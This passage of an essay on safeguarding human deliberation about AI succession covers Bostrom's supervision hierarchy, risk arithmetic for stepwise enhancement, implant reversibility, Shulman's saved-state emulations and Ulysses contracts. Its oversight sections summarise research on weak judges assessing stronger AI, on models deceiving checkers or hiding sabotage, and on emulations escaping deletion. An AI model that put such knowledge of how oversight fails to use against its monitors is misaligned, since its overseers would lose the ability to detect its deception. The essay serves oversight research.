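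Bostrom gives the supervisors enormous advantages to make up for their lesser ability. They can record everything their subordinates say and do while staying hidden themselves. They can reward, punish, pause or delete a subordinate, or restore it to an earlier state. They can put it in a simulated world, invite it to join a conspiracy, and see what it does. They might also read its private thoughts and change its emotions.

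He admits that this resembles a North Korean labour camp. To make it more acceptable, he would use only volunteers, house them comfortably, let them withdraw at any time, and store those who withdraw so that the project can restart them later in better conditions. He notes that the right to withdraw matters only if supervisors do not use their powers to make volunteers afraid of being switched off.

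Bostrom also leaves open how many layers each supervisor has to watch. Supervisors who watch only the adjacent layer have to trust its members' reports about everyone beyond it. To check those reports directly, they would have to judge minds two or three steps more capable than their own, which the small steps were supposed to make unnecessary. The hierarchy also doesn't protect anyone from its rulers, and so much power might corrupt them.

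### Bostrom's doubts

The procedure is only as reliable as its tests, and the project can validate those only on the range of ability that already exists. An interview known to expose most ordinary liars, for example, might not expose one cleverer than anyone who has ever lived. Bostrom's remedies are smaller steps and longer trials.

Both take time, and a project racing a rival may lose by being careful. He thinks a well-funded project without close competitors could accept the delay. One with competitors probably could not, unless it was sure they were accepting the same delay.

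Some flaws may also be too subtle to show up early. A slight preference for one's own kind does little harm in a person with no power, but might matter enormously in a superintelligence. So he wants the unmodified originals to keep checking members who passed review long ago.

Bostrom is not sure that the less capable could stay in charge. Judging by historical societies, he thinks it implausible that the institution would withstand the resistance if the humans discovered that most of their superintelligent subordinates were corrupt and tried to undo many of the enhancements. He also observes that chimpanzees do not rule humans. He finds the question less clear when the whole society is software and supervisors can pause anyone. He doubts that adding checks always makes a system safer, because a more complicated institution can fail in more ways. He concludes only that the idea deserves further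 exploration.

### How small changes add up

A review panel could also miss the slow decline that researchers could miss by comparing each implant only with the one before. Suppose that examiners score people from 0 to 100 on their concern for strangers, and that the average score is 70. The panel allows each enhancement to shift the average by up to 2 points from its level just before that step. If every enhancement lowers the average by the full 2 points, 20 steps will lower it to 30 without the panel ever breaking its rule.

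Now suppose the average may never move more than 5 points from the original 70. The first two enhancements lower it to 66. The third would lower it to 64, so the process stops after the second.

Forty points is the worst case. If each enhancement were equally likely to raise or lower the score by 2 points, after 20 steps the score would typically be about 9 points (2 × √20) from where it started. The 5-point limit would still halt more than nine in ten such series by the twentieth step, and it would also halt a series that was making people better. It therefore seems sensible to apply strict limits only to the few convictions that people have agreed to protect, and to treat reaching a limit as a reason to pause and investigate.

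Measuring from the original also has a statistical advantage. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 15 points. Researchers then need about 880 enhanced and 880 unenhanced people for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point shift, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. They need only about 140 of each to detect a 5-point shift.

The same calculation is a reason against very small steps. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many people, so detecting a 1-point shift takes about 3,500 in each group. Bostrom's project, with 1,000 emulations, could not run such a trial. A country could, but a larger trial would corrupt more people if the treatment proved unsafe.

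Missed corruption accumulates in a similar way. Suppose that each step carries a 3% chance that the enhancement corrupts people and the panel fails to notice. The chance of getting through one step without this happening is 0.97. The chance that it happens at least once in 20 steps is

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46.

A panel that was right 97% of the time would therefore leave the society with a 46% chance of at least one undetected corruption over 20 steps. To keep that chance to 5%, the society would have to cut the risk at each step to about one in 390.

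Dividing a big change into smaller ones does not reduce the total risk by itself. Twenty steps with a 3% risk each carry a total risk of 46%, and so do ten steps of twice the size with a 6% risk each. Smaller steps help only if halving a step cuts its risk by more than half. It may well, because reviewers understand small changes better. If halving each step cut its risk from 3% to 0.75%, the 40 half-sized steps would carry a total risk of 26%.

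These figures optimistically assume that a mistake at one step does not affect the next. An enhancement that made people a little too trusting of enhancements would, once it had spread, make every later panel more lenient and raise the 3%. Unmodified originals would not be affected in this way. If they eventually caught two-thirds of what the panels had missed, the chance of an undetected corruption would fall to about 18%. But this would get harder with every step, as the people they were reviewing moved further beyond them.

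### Fixed stopping points

People could try to avoid this kind of drift by deciding after each step whether they had gone far enough. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander (2012) explains why this may fail. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he does not want people to die. Then someone offers him a million dollars to take a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to kill. He would still be very peaceful with 99% of his pacifism, and the money could save lives, so he accepts.

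Gandhi might decide, after careful thought, that he can safely take five of these pills but no more. But by the time someone offers him the sixth, he has only 95% of his pacifism and cares a little less about keeping the rest, so dropping to 90% seems acceptable. If every version of Gandhi is comfortable with becoming 5% more murderous, he will keep taking pills until he is killing people, even though none of his choices seemed terrible to him when he made them.

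Alexander suggests that Gandhi choose a stopping point before he takes the first pill and give himself a strong reason not to pass it. He could swear an oath to stop at five. If he does not trust himself to keep it, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls such a boundary a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied the choices people settle on because they stand out. His other example is a man who wants to stop playing a computer game at midnight. Midnight works as a limit because it is a round number, but once he has played until ten past, another ten minutes will always seem harmless.

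A society could set similar fences before it permits the first enhancement, such as a maximum number of steps or a date on which it will pause. The most natural fence is probably the upper end of existing human ability, which would let people become as capable as the most capable unenhanced person, but no more so. This limit is easy to recognise, and it keeps everyone within the range on which examiners can validate their tests. Whoever enforces the fence must not be undergoing enhancement, just as the friend who holds Gandhi's possessions must not be taking the pills.

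Gandhi's case is simpler than a real one, because he knows exactly what the pill does and that it is bad. People who have taken five enhancements may want a sixth because they have grown careless, or because they have become wise enough to see that the fence is in the wrong place. The commenter under *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* who stressed promises worried about this, and advised changing small parts of a mind one by one while keeping its overall structure, with monitors at several levels. A very old version could pass its judgements to an intermediate version, which would still have the power to roll the newest one back. But some version of the mind would have to be able to rewrite these arrangements, or they would eventually turn into a "stupid broken formality".

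That advice conflicts with Alexander's. If enhanced people can rewrite the rules whenever they like, they are like Gandhi with no oath, but if nobody can, the society may be stuck with its first guess. A reasonable compromise is to let the fence move only after a long delay, and only if people who have taken none of the enhancements agree. Moving a fence once need not bring down all the others. Alexander points out that parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years, and that people there accept the ban as an exception to free speech with a recognisable boundary.

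### Can weaker judges assess stronger minds?

The unmodified reviewers will be useful only if they can judge people more capable than themselves. There are no strongly enhanced humans to test this on, but AI researchers have run many experiments in which weaker judges, human or AI, assess stronger AI systems.

More capable AI systems can be harder to check. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that weak systems often contradict themselves when they get a problem wrong, which makes their errors easy to spot. Strong systems make an early mistake and then reason from it consistently, so checkers are more likely to accept their wrong answers. In *FormalJudge* (2026), ordinary AI judges became worse at detecting deception as the systems they judged grew more capable. Judges that used formal verification, in which a computer checks claims by strict logical rules, stayed above 90% accuracy,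 and even a small judge did well. But formal verification needs a precise statement of what counts as correct. A panel could use it to check a mathematical argument, but not to check whether values are good, because nobody can write such a statement for good values.

Human judges do somewhat better when they hear both sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on scientific topics that few of them knew well. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after they read a debate between two copies of a strong AI model. Accuracy did not improve among judges who could instead question a single AI that argued for one answer. Guessing would have been right half the time, so 58% is a modest result.

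An enhanced woman who explains to a panel why she now favours AI succession is a single advocate, so the panel should also hear from someone equally able who tries to show that she is wrong. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examined when such a critic helps, using five pairs of AI models in which a stronger model proposed solutions to programming or logic problems and a weaker one judged them. Adding a critic improved the judgements in three of the pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims without checking them. A single independent critique produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing.

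A panel should appoint a critic whose abilities match those of the person under review. The critic needs to have gained those abilities in a different way, since two people who took the same treatment may share its effects. This requirement conflicts with Bostrom's plan to give each enhancement to everyone once it passes review. A society that keeps several kinds of enhancement in use could recruit independent critics more easily.

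These experiments had known answers, but a panel judging someone's values often has nothing to check its conclusion against. One response is to break a hard question into easier ones. Reviewers who want to know whether a man has become less trustworthy could first ask which of 40 recorded promises he kept. If he broke three, they would then have to judge whether he was right to. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which discusses the supervision of AI research, warns that some of the smaller questions are likely to remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree. Breaking up the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often that is true.

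How a panel decides also matters. When Carro and colleagues combined human judges' separate votes and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting the judges discuss the question with one another after the debate added nothing. In panels of AI judges, requiring consensus made the results worse. When all the members were copies of one model, minority members who were right gave up their answer more often than those who were wrong. Mixing models reversed this, while enlarging the panel from three to seven made no clear difference. Human reviewers may not behave like AI ones, but it would take little effort to choose a varied panel, hold a secret vote before any discussion, and not require unanimity.

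### When smaller steps make things worse

Bostrom's procedure relies on a chain of judgements, each across a small gap in ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such a chain would succeed. They rated AI models on the Elo scale used in chess, on which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. The models then played four games that imitate supervision, such as finding sabotage hidden in computer code. Every step in a chain has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step.

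For a total gap of 400 points, and with the best number of links, the researchers estimated a 52% chance of success at judging debates, where a guess would succeed half the time. In the other three games the chance was between 9% and 14%. It generally fell as the gap grew. The games were simple and the models had been instructed to deceive, so the percentages are weak evidence about people. The researchers also assumed that the links were independent.

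Their formula is more useful than their percentages because it shows when small steps help. Suppose that reviewers have to cross a gap of 800 points, that greater general ability improves people's skill at deceiving and at detecting deception equally fast, and that a reviewer and a deceiver of equal ability are evenly matched. The reviewers then have about a 1% chance of succeeding in a single leap. Taking four steps of 200 points lowers their chance to 0.3% because, although each step is easier than the leap, they have to succeed at all four.

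If the reviewer has a 400-point advantage over a deceiver of equal ability, the reviewer's chance of success is 9% with a single leap and 33% with four steps. In this model, smaller steps help only if reviewers have some advantage other than cleverness. Bostrom's supervisors have several, since they can read their subordinates' thoughts and test them without being seen. Reviewers of ordinary people would have far fewer.

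### From a project to a civilisation

Bostrom suggests in a note that a society of biological humans might keep the less capable in charge if it had advanced surveillance, medical techniques for manipulating minds, or enough wealth to employ a vast number of security staff. His example has one supervisor for every two workers. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees and 189,000 informers for some 16 million people, or roughly one for every 60. Supervision at anything like Bostrom's ratio would make it hard for people to think freely about the future of humanity.

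Some of the methods would not work on biological people. An examiner can return an emulation to the same saved state a thousand times and offer it a different temptation each time, whereas a person would remember the first temptation and expect the second. Bostrom notes that a clever emulation may still suspect that it is being tested, and that the results become less reliable as it develops away from the tested state. For biological people, the reviewers would have to rely mainly on hostile questioning, independent critics, time, and records made before the treatment.

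A project also has an owner, whose values set the standard and who can stop the work. In a civilisation, the reviewers and the people they review are fellow citizens who may disagree about which values are sound. Keeping corrupted emulations out of key decisions is an internal project rule, but doing the same to citizens could mean taking away their votes because a panel disapproved of how they had changed. If the panel counted support for AI succession as a sign of corruption, it would decide the outcome before anyone voted. It should base its findings on other evidence, publish its reasons and allow appeals. A failed review could bar someone from further enhancement and from any office that regulates it, without affecting their ordinary rights.

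In Bostrom's project, the first people to receive an enhancement are a small minority with no special influence. In a civilisation, they could easily be wealthy investors, senior officials or the scientists who invented the treatment. Twenty such people might have more influence over the next decision than a million other people. Choosing the first recipients by lottery would reduce this danger.

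Competition between countries would replace competition between projects. A country that studied each enhancement for ten years would need 200 years to take 20 steps, while a neighbour that studied each for one year would need 20 years. The cautious country's citizens might travel abroad for treatment, or its government might shorten the reviews. A long reflection is supposed to begin only after humanity has made itself safe, which should reduce the pressure to race. Even so, countries would probably need a treaty setting a minimum review period.

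At ten years a step, the original reviewers would also die before the process was half finished. Younger unenhanced people could replace them, but their outlook would have drifted. A society that could emulate people could avoid this by storing emulations of some volunteers before the first enhancement and waking a fresh copy of each whenever it needed a review. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that digital error correction could preserve a set of values almost perfectly for millions or even billions of years. The copies would still have to learn about everything that had happened since they were stored, probably from enhanced teachers who might influence them. They would also bring back the prejudices of their own time, so it would be wiser for their objections to start an inquiry than to decide the matter.

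Reviewing enhancements in small steps does not by itself prevent enhanced people from deciding on AI succession. Bostrom's procedure limits the number of enhanced people only while an enhancement is on trial. Once the panel approves it, the project gives it to everyone except the originals. A civilisation that did the same would soon have an almost entirely enhanced electorate and a few dozen unmodified reviewers, who might be the only people to notice that something had gone wrong. They could not enforce an unwelcome finding against everyone else, so they would need the backing of a large unenhanced public with the legal power to halt the next step.

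## Making enhancement reversible

Halting the next enhancement does nothing about the ones people already have. If reviewers discover that the fourth of ten steps made everyone less honest, a society will want reversion, the return of enhanced people to an earlier state. Bostrom's project could revert an emulation by restoring a stored copy. For people with bodies, a treatment may be reversible in one sense and permanent in another, so anyone who has to approve it should ask four separate questions:

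1. Can anyone physically undo the change?
2. Will the enhanced person agree to that?
3. What else will they lose?
4. Which of its effects on other people will remain?

The answers differ a good deal between methods.

| | Undoing it | Agreement | What the person loses | What remains for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Hours to months after the last dose | Anyone can secretly refuse to stop | Mostly speed or stamina, and perhaps a job | Decisions made under the drug |
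| Implants | Often hours after switching off, though scars stay | The wearer may not notice any fault | Abilities and habits built around the device | The same, plus anyone who relied on those abilities |
| Gene changes before birth | Impossible for most traits | The person has no earlier self to consult | Part of the only self they have had | Descendants who inherit the change |
| Emulation | Complete, if someone kept a saved state | The running copy may regard it as death | Everything since the save | All the work of every copy |

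### How much doctors can undo

For most drugs, the body removes half of what is left in a fixed time, called the half-life, so about 3% remains after five half-lives. Meier and D'Sa (2025) note in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* that the half-lives of psychoactive drugs range from a few hours to several weeks. A drug with a three-hour half-life is nearly gone by the next day, while one with a three-week half-life takes about 15 weeks. The drug may also have changed the brain in ways that outlast it, and stopping can cause withdrawal symptoms, so someone in their first week without a drug may be further from their original self than they were while taking it.

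Deep brain stimulation gives the best evidence about implants. Surgeons place electrodes deep inside the brain, and a device in the chest sends current through them, usually to treat a movement disorder such as Parkinson's disease. Meier and D'Sa report that most of its mental effects fade within a few hours of switching off the current. But the scars are permanent, and years of stimulation may slowly alter the surrounding tissue.

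Switching off a deep brain stimulator does not guarantee that its effects will end. They usually fade quickly, but there are exceptions. *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a Parkinson's patient with no personal or family history of bipolar disorder who became manic after the operation and remained so long after the stimulation had stopped.

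Patients may also see no reason to use the switch. *Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (2006) reports on two people who developed hypomania, a milder form of mania, after the same operation. Both could move far better than before. Neither complained of side effects, but their families did, and the doctors cured the hypomania by adjusting the settings. A society could therefore let relatives and old friends ask for an examination of an enhanced person, though this would work less well once the relatives had the same implant.

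### The patient who chose with the stimulator off

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a harder case from the Netherlands. A 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease had been receiving deep brain stimulation for three years when he entered hospital with mania caused by the treatment. He behaved chaotically, had an inflated idea of his own importance and had run up serious debts. A mood stabiliser didn't help, and he was no longer competent to make decisions.

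Changing the settings restored his insight and judgement, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. No setting in between avoided both problems. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) explain in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* that, as the disease advanced, the margin between too little and too much stimulation had narrowed until it disappeared.

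That left him a choice between living in a nursing home, bedridden but with a clear mind, and living on a long-stay psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself. The doctors considered him competent only without stimulation, so they asked him in that state. He chose the stimulation and, as he wished, they arranged his legal commitment to a psychiatric hospital.

The doctors let the patient decide in his unaltered state, while he was competent, and he chose to give up his competence. Consulting people in their unaltered state does not guarantee that they will choose to stay in it. He was also under pressure when he decided, because without the alteration he lay in bed unable to move. A surgeon whose job depended on her implant would be under similar pressure to switch it back on.

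The patient kept the change but lost the freedom to do more damage with it. His doctors treated whether he could keep the change and how freely he could act on it as separate questions, and a society could do the same with someone whose enhancement it distrusts. Switching the device off did not clear his debts.

### Asking both versions

In the Dutch case, the patient was competent in only one of the two states. An enhanced person will usually be competent both with and without the enhancement, and may give a different answer in each state. Meier and D'Sa invent a patient called Ruth, who has a stimulator for Parkinson's disease and has just learned that she has bowel cancer. She understands both options whether the device is on or off. With it on, her mood is low and she prefers a simple operation that would leave the cancer in place. With it off, she feels able to face a harder operation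 that might remove the cancer.

They suggest that doctors routinely offer to ask such patients twice, and propose five ways of dealing with a disagreement between the two answers. These would also apply to a woman who favours AI succession when her implant is on and opposes it when the implant is off.

- Her usual state could decide. That makes sense for surgery, because she will live with the result in that state, but people who never switched off would always get the answer their implants favoured.
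- Her latest answer could decide, as it normally does in medicine. Whoever scheduled the interviews could then choose the outcome.
- Her earliest answer could decide. English law does not allow this for competent patients, who may always change their minds, and it would ignore anything she had learned since.
- Examiners could write down her reasons in each state and show them to her in the other.
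- Someone could redesign the options until she gave the same answer in both states. She might, for example, accept a fifty-year postponement whether the implant was on or off.

Meier and D'Sa do not say which method is best in general, because that depends on what makes a preference authentic, which philosophers disagree about. They expect the exchange of reasons to give the most detailed assessment, but it has no neutral judge, because the person reads her earlier reasons with the implant either on or off. People also tend to fit the effects of stimulation into a coherent story about why they decided as they did.

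With the implant off, the woman may remember being convinced by an argument for succession that she can no longer follow. If she still supports succession, she may be deferring to her enhanced self. Examiners should ask her to explain the argument and give little weight to her agreement if she can't.

Exchanging reasons seems the best way to gather evidence for the verdict, and redesigning the options seems the best way to reach a decision. If neither produces agreement, the default applies, and that person's support is not grounds for going ahead with AI succession. Meier and D'Sa would never let doctors force a competent patient to switch off a device. A society could respect that and still make periodic interviews with the device off a condition of joining a trial, provided it told volunteers beforehand.

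### The patient who wanted to keep her implant

Rita Leggett, an Australian with lifelong epilepsy, was 49 when surgeons in Melbourne gave her an experimental implant in 2010. The device, made by the Seattle company NeuroVista, recorded her brain activity through electrodes on the brain's surface, and a unit she carried showed a red light when a seizure was likely. According to *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, a *New Yorker* article, the warning gave her time to take medication, and she stopped having seizures and had, for the first time, a self she could trust.

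*How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) draws on interviews over six years with Leggett, a participant in this trial. She described becoming more able to act for herself and feeling more continuous as a person. Then NeuroVista ran out of money, and in 2013 she had to give up the device. The researchers report lasting trauma, and think the removal may have violated her rights because it took away abilities she had gained with the implant. When a journalist visited her in 2020, she wept and said she missed the device.

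The *Star-Telegram* adds that she tried to buy the device, offered to take out a second mortgage, and was the last participant to have hers removed. Marcello Ienca, one of the researchers, told reporters that if an implant can become part of someone's self, only medical necessity could justify removing it without their consent. Cassinadri (2025), in *The Right to Mental Integrity*, treats the device as part of her extended mind and calls the harm severe and irreversible.

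The *New Yorker* account makes the removal sound less like coercion. The people running the trial were sympathetic and let her keep the implant for as long as they could. But with the company gone, nobody would have been available to help if the battery ran out, a wire broke or the site became infected. She lost the implant because the company went bankrupt, not because anyone judged that she would be better off without it, so much of the remedy is financial. A company that sells a long-lasting enhancement should pay in advance into a fund that will maintain it if the company fails.

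The same device made another participant miserable, so no single rule about the implant could have suited both women. It correctly warned her of as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day, which she had not known about. She became depressed and was enormously relieved when surgeons took it out. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the 15 people who received the implant and found that some came to feel it was part of them while others felt estranged.

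Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, ask whether a trial participant's advance agreement to an implant's removal still justifies removing it after the participant has come to depend on it. They accept that the original consent may have been valid, but the participant gave it before knowing what life with the implant was like. They would ask for consent again at regular intervals and treat leaving a study as a separate decision from giving up the implant. *Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies* also says that people who withdraw may request removal or refuse it.

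A person corrupted by an enhancement would also refuse to have it reversed. Zhao and Lin reply that a competent person is not less autonomous just because their preferences have changed since the operation. That is persuasive in the case of Leggett, whose implant threatened nobody. If it had made her indifferent to other people, they would have had a legitimate interest in how much power she held, but a much weaker claim over the implant itself.

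Together, the two cases support dividing the decision. The enhanced person should decide whether to keep the enhancement, after an interview with it switched off if that is possible. Other people should decide, under public rules, what influence that person may have over AI succession while doubts remain. A panel would then order reversion only as a last resort, for people who remain dangerous even when they hold no office. An earlier self's right to order reversion would need a separate justification.

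### Saved states

Enhancement seems easier to reverse in an emulation, because a saved state is an exact record of an earlier self. Shulman (2010) explains in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* how saved states could also prevent values from changing at all.

An organisation saves the state of an emulation at a particular moment. Every copy made from that file starts with the same loyalties and dispositions, so the organisation can learn about all of them by testing some. It gives the test copies psychological examinations, puts them in staged situations and inspects their software directly. Once it trusts the saved state, it puts copies to work. Their values may start to diverge as they have different experiences, so the organisation deletes each copy after a short period and starts a fresh one from the same file. This routine reversion corrects drift without anyone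 having to detect it first.

The drawback is the deletion of enormous numbers of short-lived emulations. Whether this amounts to killing depends on what a person is. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys someone's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly more than a third thought the person would survive, and slightly fewer thought they would die. He suggests that some emulations would find being replaced by last night's copy no worse than forgetting a night of heavy drinking. But the survey asked whether a person continues in an identical body, while the copy that remains after an emulation is deleted never lived through that emulation's final week.

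Shulman expects that emulations who care mainly about their own survival would try to escape. The system would therefore depend on emulations who accept deletion for the sake of the group. He thinks competition would favour groups of such emulations, which he calls superorganisms. In a long reflection, this would bias the deliberators, because people who don't mind being replaced by a copy may also be unusually relaxed about AI replacing humanity.

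In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubted that such loyalty was necessary, because emulations could agree to the terms of their lives, including when they would end, before anyone copied them. Each copy would remember agreeing. That is better than deleting someone without warning, but a copy may later change its mind, and holding it to the agreement raises the same problem as holding Leggett to hers.

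He also argued that relying on brief copies of one mind would greatly reduce innovation. Copies that adapt to different tasks learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge this knowledge back into one mind. This could be a fatal weakness for moral deliberation. A million copies that lived for a week each would do about 19,000 years of thinking between them, but none would think about anything for longer than a week. They could leave notes for their successors, but the notes could drift. If the organisation censored the notes to prevent that, no copy could persuade the others that the original had been wrong.

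Shulman also warned that a government could use this technique to copy one trusted mind billions of times to staff its army, bureaucracy and police, perhaps with one copy watching each of the other residents. Such a government might enforce a liberal constitution or prevent the development of terrible weapons. It might equally impose "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism", which he counts as a threat on the scale of human extinction. Past tyrannies relied on officials who could grow old, have doubts or change sides, which returning officials to the same loyal state every week would prevent.

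He offers part of a remedy in his discussion of treaties. Rival states could enforce an agreement through joint teams of copies from each side, in which any member could alert the outside world to a violation. They could also regularly restore the inspectors to earlier saved versions, so that nobody took secrets home. A long reflection could use mixed teams too, and divide custody of the saved files among groups that distrust one another. It would also be safest to keep restored copies out of the police and the army.

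### Changes that people inherit

Reversal can do the least for people whose genes were edited before birth, because they have no earlier outlook to return to. Their brains developed with the edit, so reversing it in adulthood would not give them the brains they would have had without it. Removing the enhancement would therefore be a new alteration to an existing person, who could object to it as strongly as anyone else would.

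The change also passes to descendants. Suppose a woman has had both copies of a gene edited, and she and all her descendants have two children each with unedited partners. Each of her children inherits one altered copy and passes it on to half of their own children on average, so on average two of her four grandchildren and two of her eight great-grandchildren carry it. The expected number of carriers in each generation stays at two, however long a society waits. To remove the change, a government would have to control whom her descendants had children with or which embryos they used, which would be worse than most of the faults it might correct.

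This is a strong reason to decide before the first birth, and scientists have repeatedly asked for a pause. In 2019, after the first births from edited embryos, 18 scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a worldwide moratorium on clinical use of such editing, suggesting perhaps five years. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine called for a ten-year international moratorium, but continued to support editing the cells of existing patients, which does not affect later generations.

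The call has no legal force and did not stop investment. By the end of 2025, at least two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, were openly working towards embryo editing. Preventive had raised about $30 million. Both companies said they wanted to prevent serious disease and would study safety first.

National laws offer more protection. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it. The United States relies on a clause in its annual spending bills that lapses unless Congress renews it. Since 2015, the clause has stopped the drug regulator from considering applications for trials of this procedure. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of a draft bill, and the full committee restored it a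 few weeks later.

Ten years would be enough to make editing more accurate in cells and animals, but not to learn what edited people are like, because nobody can study edited adults until about twenty years after the first births. A long reflection should keep prohibiting edits that might affect motives until someone makes the case for allowing them. Under a moratorium with a fixed end, editing becomes permissible on that date whether or not anyone has learned more by then.

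### What reversal cannot recall

Even a perfect reversal restores only the person and does not undo what they decided while enhanced. Suppose 600,000 people take an enhancement, a referendum then approves a preparatory step towards AI succession by 5.2 million votes to 4.8 million, and examiners later discover that the treatment corrupts judgement. All 600,000 return to their earlier state. If they voted 500,000 to 100,000 in favour, they decided the result, because everyone else was evenly split. Because ballots are secret, nobody can establish how they voted unless officials counted the two groups separately. The society can hold another vote, but by then voters will have lived with the policy for years, and some will have jobs that depend on it.

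Arguments are even harder to withdraw. In an experiment published in 1994, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one corrected this, stating that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. A brilliant essay in favour of succession would probably keep influencing its readers after they learned that its author had been corrupted.

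Perhaps a society should keep the work of enhanced people even after their enhancements are reversed. An argument, such as a mathematical proof, can be sound whatever is wrong with its author. A society that suppressed everything enhanced people had written would lose much of what it had hoped to gain from them. It would do better to record which treatments each author had taken, and to ask independent critics to recheck the work if one of those treatments turned out to be harmful.

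Institutions can also make enhancement hard to reverse in practice. If enhanced engineers redesign a power grid so that only enhanced people can run it, reverting them will cause blackouts, which gives the society a strong reason to overlook evidence of corruption. Every essential system should therefore have to pass a regular test in which unenhanced staff run it without help, much as hospitals test their emergency generators.

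### Time limits and trial periods

One way to keep reversal possible is to make an enhancement lapse unless somebody renews it. Society can then end a change by doing nothing. A drug lapses when the prescription runs out. An implant could return to a basic setting after five years, and an emulation's licence to run a modified version of itself could expire. An edited genome cannot lapse, so the time limit could apply only to the permission to edit more embryos.

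The rule fails if enhanced people decide on renewal while enhanced. Suppose 10 of 100 enhanced people are corrupted, all 10 want to keep the treatment, and 70 of the other 90 do too. Eighty people renew, and the corrupted share rises from 10% to 12.5%. People should instead decide after a period without the enhancement, long enough for its effects to fade and any withdrawal symptoms to pass. Renewal should also require a new review of the evidence from everyone who has had the treatment.

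If everyone's implant lapsed on the same day, half the hospitals might close. Staggered dates would avoid this and also allow users whose implants were off to be compared with those whose implants were on. If each implant were off for one month in every five years, a sixtieth of implants would be off at any time. Among 600,000 users, that is 10,000 people, enough for the comparison. It would detect only effects that faded within the month, so it could not replace a comparison with people who had never been enhanced.

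Leggett's experience is a reason not to apply this rule mechanically. A device that restores an ordinary ability, or one that someone has built a life around, should not stop working because a committee missed a deadline. The rule could require the interview and the month off only where they are medically safe, and let people keep long-standing implants while restricting their part in decisions about succession.

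That restriction matters most during a trial period, when a treatment's effects are still unknown. People in a trial could speak, publish, advise and vote in ordinary elections, but they could not cast a binding vote on AI succession or on the rules for enhancement. Volunteers would agree to this when they enrolled. The trial should continue at least until the slowest effect that researchers have reason to fear would have appeared, which could take decades for some treatments.

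The society should forbid any vote on succession while a large share of the population is still in an enhancement trial. Long trials will tempt people to vote before the research is finished, and because trial participants are barred from voting, an early vote would leave the decision to those who had declined to take part. Supporters of succession would find the delay frustrating, but they could still win the later vote, whereas nobody could reverse a mistaken decision to let AI replace humanity.

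## Giving earlier selves a veto

Before taking an enhancement, a person could give somebody else the power to overrule them afterwards. This is a Ulysses contract, in which a person binds a later self whose judgement they expect to distrust. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore his pleas for release. Similarly, a woman who opposes AI succession could arrange that if an implant changes her mind, her vote in favour will count only if her earlier self agrees.

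### Self-binding directives in psychiatry

The best-developed Ulysses contracts are self-binding directives, in which psychiatric patients consent in advance to compulsory treatment during a later crisis. They suit people whose illness comes and goes. A man with bipolar disorder may know from experience that he will refuse medication and spend his savings during a manic episode, and he may want his doctors to step in before he does. The Netherlands has had a law on such directives since 2008 and revised it in 2020. Very few other countries have one, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023). Germany has no such law, although an international team including researchers from Ruhr University Bochum (2023) concluded that the directives' benefits clearly outweigh their risks.

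The text of the statute from the Dutch government sets out this procedure:

1. A patient aged 16 or over writes the directive with the clinician responsible for their care. It states when compulsory care must begin, what it may include, how long it may last and when it must end. It also names the relatives to contact and gives the directive's own period of validity.
2. An independent doctor or other approved expert certifies that the patient is able to weigh their interests in the matter. The patient, the clinician and the medical director all sign, and the public prosecutor receives a copy.
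3. If the crisis comes, the prosecutor asks a judge to authorise the care. The judge hears the patient, unless the patient is unable or unwilling to speak, and must rule within three working days instead of the usual three weeks.
4. If the judge agrees, the first authorisation lasts for at most six months.

The patient may change or withdraw the directive, but only by repeating the first two steps, including the certificate of competence. A patient in a manic episode therefore cannot simply cancel it.

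Few patients have completed a directive, and the procedure often fails those who have. Van Melle's team interviewed 21 people with experience of the system, including seven patients. One patient's directive tolerated a bit of excitement, which was hard to tell from the start of a mania. Another patient's sister warned the clinic that something was wrong, but staff had seen the patient the day before and noticed nothing. Within weeks, the sister was clearly right. In a third case, the hospital ward learned of a directive only a week after the patient arrived. A nurse practitioner described a case that everyone, including the court, agreed was urgent, but the court still did not rule within three days.

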